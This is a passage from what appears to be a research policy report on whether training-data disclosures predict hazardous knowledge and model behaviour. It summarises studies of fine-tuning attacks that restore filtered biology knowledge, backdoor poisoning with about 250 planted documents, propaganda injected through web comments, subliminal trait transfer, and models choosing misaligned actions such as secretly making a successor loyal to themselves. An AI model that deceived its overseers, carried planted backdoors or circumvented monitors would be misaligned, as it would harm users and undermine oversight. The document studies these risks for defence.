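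If developers adopted ranges, a regulator or standards body should set the bins before it sees the data. A developer that chose its own bins could place the boundaries so that an embarrassing figure fell into a harmless-looking range, and analysts could not compare companies whose bins differed. Ranges would also suit auditors, who can use a random sample to confirm a range more easily than an exact figure.

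The table would also have to be short. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (Abowd, Alvisi and colleagues, 2017) warns that every published statistic reveals a little confidential information, and that too many accurate ones can destroy confidentiality completely. A developer should therefore use its narrowest ranges for the rows that matter most to safety, such as virology, and wide ones for the figures that mainly interest competitors.

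## Whether data statistics predict hazardous knowledge

A training data disclosure with a row as narrow as virology reveals some information a developer would rather keep secret, so the row should be useful to analysts. It can be useful only if a model's knowledge of a subject depends on how much of its training text covered that subject. There is strong evidence of this for small models and ordinary facts, but much less evidence for the largest models and for dangerous knowledge.

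### Counting mentions

In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, and found that language models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Other teams have since studied the same link in models with publicly searchable training data.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as the capital of France. For each fact, they counted the documents in the training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model, that contained both halves (for example, "France" and "Paris"). The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the model's chance of recalling the fact, so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

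That correlation describes groups of facts, and single facts are harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the document count that best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't. This cut-off classified 60 to 84 percent of facts correctly, depending on the language. In English the cut-off was 108 documents, and it was right for 82 percent of facts. But the model knew roughly 80 percent of the English facts, so always guessing "known" would have done nearly as well. In Catalan the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cut-off, which the team attributes largely to English text about the same facts. A table of virology text by language would therefore understate what a model knows in smaller languages.

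The effect of missing facts is easier to predict. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched the 97 million documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models, for the answers to two standard sets of questions. On one set, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered about 20 percent of questions correctly when the answer was in the data, and 0.8 percent when the search had found no answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost nothing correctly however often the answer appeared, so an analyst can't infer much from a count without knowing the model's size.

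The method of counting also matters. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of people, places and organisations in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and then trained models on it. The models scored 66 percent on questions about pairs of names that often appear together, but only 7.4 percent overall. When the researchers searched for the names as plain text, as few as 27 percent of the results were relevant, compared with more than 97 percent when they used the labels. A developer that counted virology papers by keyword could make errors just as large.

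### Training without the dangerous papers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a developer can remove knowledge by removing text, which correlations don't prove. It compared models trained from scratch with and without papers on dangerous biology.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model had extracted from papers related to biological threats. The second used a small classifier to predict which of the flagged documents were really about the subject. Together, the stages added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

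The "strong" filter used only the list of terms and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter handled the pretraining documents the same way but kept flagged midtraining documents that the classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96 percent of the midtraining documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

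O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. A model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

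| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered scores to about chance when the models rated each answer separately, but scores stayed about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. The models' general abilities barely changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers over 10,000 steps. The team found that these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary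 Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

The team doesn't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Good text for the attack may be harder to obtain, because producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

Even so, filtering is much better evidence of ignorance than a refusal is.

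### What a filter rate measures

Most of the 8.42 percent that the filter removed was probably harmless, so the figure does not measure how much dangerous biology is on the web. Random samples of what even the weak version removed included a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that Covid cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code. On labelled test documents, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the papers it was meant to catch (its recall), but those papers made up only 44 to 58 percent of everything it flagged. The team did not measure either figure on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

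The strong filter removed nearly twice as much midtraining text as the weak one, with similar results. A higher filter rate may therefore mean only that the filter is less precise.

The analyst needs to know how much hazardous text got through the filters. Suppose 5 billion tokens of a 5-trillion-token corpus, or 0.1 percent, are hazardous, and two filters each remove 5 percent of the corpus. A filter with 98 percent recall leaves 100 million hazardous tokens, while one with 99.9 percent recall leaves 5 million. The developer would report the same filter rate for both, although the first leaves 20 times as much hazardous text.

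With the 98 percent filter, about one in 50,000 remaining documents would be hazardous, so an auditor would have to read about 150,000 random documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Reading mainly documents that barely passed the filter should reduce the work considerably. The auditor would have to check separately, through confidential access and proofs, whether the developer applied the filter to the data it trained on.

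Filter rates also depend on whether the filter removes documents or tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered tokens, removing individual words and passages instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match the largest document-filtered models at predicting medical text with about 30 times less computing power, and the largest token-filtered models with more than 7,000 times less. However, when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

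Two models with the same filter rate can differ greatly in how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20 percent of tokens from the training data of several models. For some models, they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that used part of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting the most medical documents. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, this took 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with the extra steps, about 20 times as many.

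Even the larger amount, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining tokens and far below the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. But Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. A developer that reports how well its model resists fine-tuning should say which test it used.

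So far developers publish almost none of this. O'Brien and colleagues list several that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers found one filter ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often don't document how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to find out why this filter failed when others succeeded.

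### Why a share alone can mislead

A developer could publish the share of virology data that remains after filtering, but the model's knowledge of virology may not rise in proportion to that share. Doubling the share may make no difference, or it may take the model from knowing almost nothing to knowing nearly everything.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text, then asked them for details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of its training text, but about 80 percent of the details when they made up 40 percent. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained at a share of 20 percent, still recalled almost none of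 the biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each.

This happens because a model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever most improves predictions. Learning one person's birthplace helps only when the text mentions that person. If such mentions are rare, general patterns in web text improve predictions more, so the model learns those instead.

Dangerous biology will never make up 30 percent of a real dataset, so what matters is how often each fact appears. Call the subject's share of the training text s, the number of distinct facts K, and the average amount of text per mention ℓ tokens. The frequency of a typical fact is then

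f = s ÷ (K × ℓ)

and the model learns the fact if f is above a threshold. The published table gives only s. If a model trains on 5 billion tokens of virology with one useful fact every 500 tokens, it sees 10 million mentions. Spread over 10,000 facts, that is 1,000 mentions each, which would put them all among the most frequent answers in the nanochat study. Spread over a million facts, it is only 10 each, and the model might learn few of them.

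Gu, Lyu and colleagues confirmed that a model can learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. They discarded half of the biographies but kept their share of the training data the same, at a level where the model had previously learned almost nothing. The model then recalled 37 percent of the details in the full set, counting those in the discarded biographies.

A share also includes text that is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, then added the results to midtraining. This would have raised the biology share without teaching the trained models anything true. The false text didn't make those models know less either, and some of their test scores rose, perhaps because they became better at guessing.

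The threshold frequency for learning a fact falls as models grow. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that this threshold was proportional to 1 ÷ M^1.152, where M is the model's size. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, although the slope varied between families. For these models, they used the popularity of Wikipedia pages as a rough guide to how often facts appear.

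If the exponent of 1.152 held for much larger models, a model 30 times as large could learn facts 50 times as rare. That would cancel out a filter that removes 98 percent of the mentions. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filters became more effective as models grew, because they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. A large filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more than a small filtered model. Safety depends on how much a model knows, so developers of larger models may need better filters.

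### How precise the figure must be

The same exponent gives a rough idea of how wide a published range can be. A tenfold range for the share leaves the analyst as uncertain about whether the model learned a given fact as an exact share with a 7.4-fold range for the model's size, because 10^(1 ÷ 1.152) is 7.4.

| Width of the published range | Equivalent uncertainty about model size |
|---|---|
| 1.33-fold (30 to 40 percent) | 1.3-fold |
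| 2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 10-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 10,000-fold (the EU's middle band for text) | About 3,000-fold |

For a dataset like the biographies, in which every fact is equally common, a model's knowledge could jump so abruptly that even a twofold range would not show whether it had learned the facts. Ranges for real subjects can be wider. Gu, Lyu and colleagues expect less abrupt jumps in mixed data because the facts vary in frequency and difficulty. A range whose top is two or three times its bottom therefore seems narrow enough, especially since the analyst can only guess at the number of facts.

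The ranges should also widen by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.01 to 0.03 percent, 0.03 to 0.1 percent and 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Ranges of equal width, such as 0 to 5 percent and 5 to 10 percent, suit large categories like code, but nearly every plausible figure for virology would fall into the lowest one.

A virology range is of little use without the model's size and the total number of training tokens. Makers of closed models often keep the size secret, but even a range would help. The developer should also state how many distinct documents the row contains and how often it repeated them, since 5 billion tokens could be 5 billion distinct tokens used once or 250 million used 20 times. The smaller set would cover fewer facts, but the model would probably learn them better. Midtraining needs its own row, as the Olmo team's synthetic mathematics problems showed.

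When a developer filters a subject out of the training data, the most useful addition to the disclosure is the filter's recall on a random sample of the actual training data, broken down by language. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was trained only on English text, and they suspect this is why it wrongly removed translation exercises. Such a filter might also miss dangerous papers in other languages.

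### Knowledge from outside the training data

Even a perfect table would describe only what a model can learn from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read facts in the abstracts that they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied text.

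Many models can now search the web, so a filtered model can still get anything that is easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a long task in which the model finds 50 papers, notices where they conflict and explains how to combine them. Readers could not infer that ability from a virology row, because it depends more on general skill than on the amount of virology in the training data.

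Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A table that classified each document by its main language would have shown no French. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might likewise learn dangerous skills from the few samples that a filter misses.

A capable model might also infer knowledge that the developer removed from its training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which language models combined separate pieces of information from their training data into general knowledge that no single document stated. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from harmless text. Rathi and Radford point out that a model would need a lot of written reasoning to reconstruct a missing subject, which would give monitoring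 systems more chances to detect the attempt. This advantage lasts only as long as models reason in writing.

The experiments cannot show how serious these problems are for leading models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached about 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size, scored 72 percent. A low virology figure is therefore good evidence that a small model without search lacks the knowledge. For a frontier model with search, a low figure only suggests that the model would need outside help or more reasoning. A high figure is more informative because it suggests that the model could have the knowledge without either.

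Filtering also seems to work differently for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts.

### Whether naming the topics would help an attacker

A developer may object that malicious readers can learn from a list of filtered subjects which knowledge is dangerous and which they would need to supply to the model themselves.

Broad category names reveal very little. WMDP-Bio's categories, such as "dual-use virology" and "bioweapons & bioterrorism", are already public, and anyone planning an attack with a virus knows that virology is relevant. An attacker can also find out that a model lacks knowledge of a subject by asking it a few questions.

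The risk grows with the amount of detail disclosed. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, their models and a random sample of 100 terms from the list, but as a precaution they did not release the documents they had removed. Those documents would have been a reading list for anyone seeking the hazardous knowledge, and good material for fine-tuning it back into a model. Their choice was sensible, although the filter also removed many harmless documents, which would have made the reading list a poor one. Documents removed by a more precise filter would be more dangerous to release.

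Recall figures need more care. If a developer reported a recall of 99 percent in English and 60 percent in another language, attackers would learn where the filter was weakest. The developer could publish the overall recall as a range and give the breakdown by language and narrow topic only to auditors. Rows that name a particular pathogen or technique could also go only to auditors. Outside analysts could still see whether the developer had filtered virology and roughly how well, which is most of what they would need to make a forecast.

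### An experiment for frontier models

A developer could answer part of the question during a training run it had already planned. Before pretraining, it would invent several thousand harmless facts, such as facts about imaginary plants, and insert them into the data at known frequencies, from one mention to 10,000. The finished model's answers would show how frequency relates to recall at that scale. This would be a larger version of the biography experiment. The developer could also leave out some facts that follow logically from the others. If the model got those right, it would have inferred them.

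Hazardous knowledge includes connected techniques and judgement as well as separate facts, so the developer would also need to remove a whole subject, such as a harmless branch of veterinary medicine. The developer could train models of several sizes on the same mixture, with filters that removed 0, 90, 98 and 99.9 percent of the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. A full set of frontier models would cost far more, so the developer might train the complete series at moderate sizes and only one filtered model at the largest size.

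Outside analysts would then use the developer's proposed table, including its ranges and companion figures, to predict each model's score before anyone tested it. The tests should include fine-tuning and web search. A second group of analysts would make the same predictions using only the models' sizes and general benchmark scores. If the first group did no better, the virology row would not be worth even a small loss of secrecy. If it did clearly better, the developer could repeat the exercise with wider ranges until the advantage disappeared, to find out how much detail it could leave out without losing that advantage.

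## Whether data statistics predict dispositions and biases

A model trained on no text about virology will probably answer virology questions badly. Behaviour is harder to predict from data statistics. A model trained on a thousand stories about deceitful machines can learn to deceive, or it can learn to recognise and avoid deceit, and the number of stories would be the same either way.

### Stories about AI systems

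The web contains many texts, from science fiction to AI safety papers, about AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to shut down. Some researchers worry that a language model learns from these texts to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then does so itself once a developer makes it an assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions of the people the system is supposed to serve.

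Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model got ordinary data. For two others, the team added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. These included news articles, research papers and stories. The system chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. For the fourth model, the team used a word list to remove most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged text, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, by repeating other text.

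The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developer's specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The team took 2,671 scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety and wrote the synthetic documents around them. It took the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents for those, to see whether any effect extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

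| Change to the training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Misaligned examples added (about 1%) | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added (about 1%) | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance, and the extra misaligned examples made no difference on the textbook scenarios. The fall to 9 percent is much stronger evidence that text about AI can change how a model acts.

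A topic table would also have failed to distinguish the model that scored 51 percent from the one that scored 9 percent, because its row for "text about AI systems" would have shown the same increase of about 1 percentage point for both. To tell them apart, an analyst would need separate figures for text in which AI systems behave well and text in which they behave badly. The size of a change to the data is also a poor guide to its effect. Removing over 9 percent of the data lowered the rate by 14 points, while adding 1 percent lowered it by 36.

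### The wrong direction

The team then post-trained all four models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers, from which the models learned to prefer the better answer in each pair. The model with aligned examples still chose misaligned actions least often. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose them 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the baseline.

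The model trained on misaligned examples now also did better than the baseline, with or without that prompt. An analyst who had seen from a disclosure that 1 percent of its training text showed AI systems misbehaving would have wrongly expected it to do worse than the baseline.

Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier research, in which early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model that represents misconduct clearly may be easier to train out of it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance could account for some of the difference.

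Prediction is also harder because similar text can leave the final model better or worse depending on when the developer uses it. When the team added misaligned documents only late in training, some models stayed worse than the baseline after post-training. For aligned documents, timing and quantity mattered surprisingly little. A model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 percent for a model trained on a tenth as many, all in the last 1 percent of training before post-training.

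The models were small, answered two-option questions, and couldn't have handled the long tasks in which a misaligned agent would do serious damage. Their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on, and its safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous user requests, with little about deception or power-seeking. Post-training that targeted those tendencies might eliminate the differences. An analyst can't use these results to predict how a given share of text will affect a frontier model, but they do show that the share alone can mislead.

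### When the text comes and whose voice it is in

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of timing more cleanly. A language model wrote short first-person comments on ordinary training documents, as an assistant with the values in a written constitution. The comments appeared in about 10 percent of documents and added 0.55 percent to the tokens. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only at the end.

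All the models then received the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that the comments had not addressed, the model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 points less often than an ordinary model. It ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The model trained on the comments late showed no such improvement, although it resisted users' attempts to bypass its safety training at least as well as the early one. A disclosure that combined the training stages would have given the same figures for both models.

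This conflicts with what Tice and colleagues found, since their late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. The studies used different kinds of text and different tests, so both results may hold, but an analyst can't assume that early text has more influence. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites other work that supports this assumption, in which behaviours from pretraining proved harder to remove later than the reverse. Its own broader conclusion is that how a developer introduces data matters as well as how much they use.

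Minder and colleagues' gains on the dilemmas also appeared only when the example conversations in post-training resembled the earlier comments in content and style, but raising the proportion of safety conversations from zero to 60 percent hardly changed the models' values. A disclosure that "10 percent of post-training data concerns safety" would therefore not have shown whether the answers matched the persona from pretraining, which mattered more. The effect also grew with scale. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain over ordinary training was only about 2 points.

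The team also found that when they rewrote the comments in the third person, the smaller model followed the constitution about as poorly as a model that had never seen them. Models apparently learn more about how to behave from text written in a voice they can adopt as their own.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect with human characters. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, on 7,216 stories in which helpers from elite universities had one harmless marker trait and other helpers had a different one. The assistant picked up the elite helpers' trait in 44.7 percent of test conversations and the other trait in 13 percent. The researchers also swapped the traits between groups to check that the traits themselves did not cause the gap. The gap almost disappeared when they raised the learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each example changes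 the model and that no table of training data would include.

The amount of text can also be small. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents in which sophisticated institutions treat animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. The documents never told the model to care about animals. On a 26-question test about animals' interests, the model scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on example conversations with similar content.

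That comparison favours the documents, since the model was trained on about 5.1 million tokens of them but only 0.19 million tokens of conversation. The same Google model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so the grades may be biased towards its own style of reasoning. More importantly for disclosure, the advantage vanished after further training on 5,000 unrelated example conversations, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. An analyst who knew about the animal documents but not the later training would have overestimated the model's compassion.

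### The political lean of a corpus

Aggregate statistics seem more likely to predict political lean, because lean should depend on broad patterns in the text. In 2023 Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained existing language models on partisan news and social media, and the models' political lean shifted slightly. The study showed that text could change a model's lean, but it did not show how much political text ordinary training data contains.

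In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political content in the training data of three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose data hardly overlap. They drew large random samples, excluded code and mathematics, and had two language models label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another classifier recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration.

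To find the models' own positions, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Because models often change their answers when the wording changes, the team worded each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version. It then calculated how closely each model's positions on the eight policies matched those in its training data.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
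|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The skew to the left is probably real. The classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratio of left to right would be larger than the measured one. A separate count based on the known lean of news outlets also found a skew to the left.

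The correlations are limited evidence that a model got its lean from its own data. Each one rests on eight points, and the confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The positions in the pretraining datasets also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one dataset. If Olmo 3 correlates at 0.92 with its pretraining data, and that data correlates at 0.96 with another dataset, then Olmo 3 must correlate at 0.77 or higher with the other dataset, even though it never trained on it. Web text in general leans the same way as the models, and a third factor could explain both. Ceron and colleagues say that they found an association and not a cause.

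The similarity also makes a "political lean" row less useful. If nearly every developer reported roughly twice as much left-leaning as right-leaning text, the figure would help explain why language models lean left as a group but would rarely help distinguish one model from another. The datasets differed in how strongly they leaned on some issues, such as free-market economic policy, so figures for single issues would be more informative than one overall ratio.

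Post-training data might distinguish models better. Olmo 3's example conversations contained less political text than its pretraining data, but that text was far more one-sided. However, Olmo 3 took the same positions before post-training, only less strongly. An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), found no significant correlation between models' views on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. This evidence is too mixed to infer a model's politics from the lean of its post-training data alone.

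### Languages and removed text

There is little evidence that language shares predict cultural bias, though they seem relevant to it. Ceron and colleagues cite a study in which changing a model's political lean in one language also changed it in others. A model's views in Polish may therefore come largely from English text, and a table showing that 0.5 percent of the data was Polish would not reveal them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite research finding that Chinese models tend to take American centre-left positions, except on topics that China censors. An analyst who predicted the models' politics from the developer's country or language would have been wrong about most topics, though right about the few censored ones, which matter a great deal.

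The share of Polish text in the training data would still help evaluators decide what to test. If the share is tiny, they should check whether the model treats Polish users' arguments the way it treats English ones.

A filter's overall removal rate doesn't show whether it removes more writing from some groups than others, a weakness the C4 audit exposed. A filter that removes 5 percent of all documents might take 5 percent from every group of writers, or 4 percent from most and 40 percent from a small minority whose dialect or subjects trigger it. To show the difference, developers would have to report removal rates separately for dialects, languages and subjects, which they could measure by running the filter on labelled samples.

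The C4 audit measured how filtering changed the text, not how a model trained on the filtered text treats people from those groups. Tice and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on some toxic text became safer because they had learned to recognise it. A filter that removes insults about a minority could have the same removal rate for "text mentioning the group" as one that removes the minority's own writing, but the opposite effect on the model.

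### When 250 documents are enough

Poisoned documents, which someone plants to give a model a hidden behaviour, are the hardest to detect from any published share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

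"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Researchers planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning.

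Gibberish output is a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. But the finding shows that bad text isn't safe just because it makes up a tiny share of the data. A developer also couldn't report the number of poisoned documents, because it would have removed any it knew about.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a subtler aim, making a model favour one company over a rival. It shows that comments strangers leave on public web pages can survive the usual filters and reach training data. In its experiments, propaganda making up 0.001 to 0.1 percent of the tokens shifted the preferences of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. After the same training on ordinary conversations, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of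 the shift and the largest under 15 percent. If that pattern continued at larger sizes, post-training would protect large models from this kind of propaganda fairly well, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those in the study.

General damage to a model follows different rules. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted text into the training data in larger amounts and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in their error measure was roughly

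Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. A published share of low-quality text would therefore help an analyst estimate the general harm to a model, but not whether it contains a hidden behaviour.

Facts about the text's origin would be more helpful for hidden behaviours. A developer could report how much of its data came from pages where anyone can post, whether it kept the comments, and how it screened sources that changed suddenly before a crawl. This would show analysts where an attacker had the best chance of tampering with the data, though it wouldn't prove that the data was clean.

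### Traits in unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often picks the cat.

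A table of topics would list the data as numbers, and reading it wouldn't help predict a model's biases. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used training examples that people and language models had screened to remove any visible connection with a chosen subject. After fine-tuning on 8,747 such examples, one model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4 percent of the time, up from 9.4 percent. Neither a keyword search nor another language model had found anything suspicious in the data beforehand.

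Wang, Xu and colleagues had some success with a method that uses the model's internal activity. They ran the examples through the model before fine-tuning, averaged the resulting activity, and added that average back in while the model answered test questions. This correctly predicted a stronger preference for Reagan, for pandas and for the United Kingdom, but the predicted figure for Reagan was only 22 percent. The method also predicted a stronger preference for New York, but that preference actually fell from 75.8 to 3.4 percent. The team also picked the best result from a range of settings, so the method looks more reliable than it would be for someone who didn't know the answer.

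Skills can also transfer this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy. A student built from the same model improved at letter counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, while a control student stayed at 26.6 percent. A student from another model family did not improve.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect reaches beyond copies of the same model:

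| Study | Teacher and student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Same model | Student names the cat in 57 to 80% of answers |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Different families | A few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Different families, both directions | No transfer for any of three animals |
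| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Same model | 97% of students beat every control, typically by 35 points |
| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Different designs | 14% of students beat every control, typically by 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used the same one million number sequences for both of its students, so the difference in results came from the students. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Olmo and Qwen models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used much smaller models but varied one thing at a time, including the starting weights, the order of the data and the data itself. They found that subliminal learning didn't require the teacher and student to share any of these. They also found the effect without LoRA, the lightweight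 fine-tuning method that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* identifies as its cause.

Researchers disagree about transfer between different model families, but traits transfer through numbers far more strongly between copies of the same model. Work that Tang and colleagues cite suggests that traits pass between families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. An analyst would therefore want to know which model wrote the synthetic text and how closely that model is related to the one trained on the text.

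### Narrow flaws with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow fault can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, even in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

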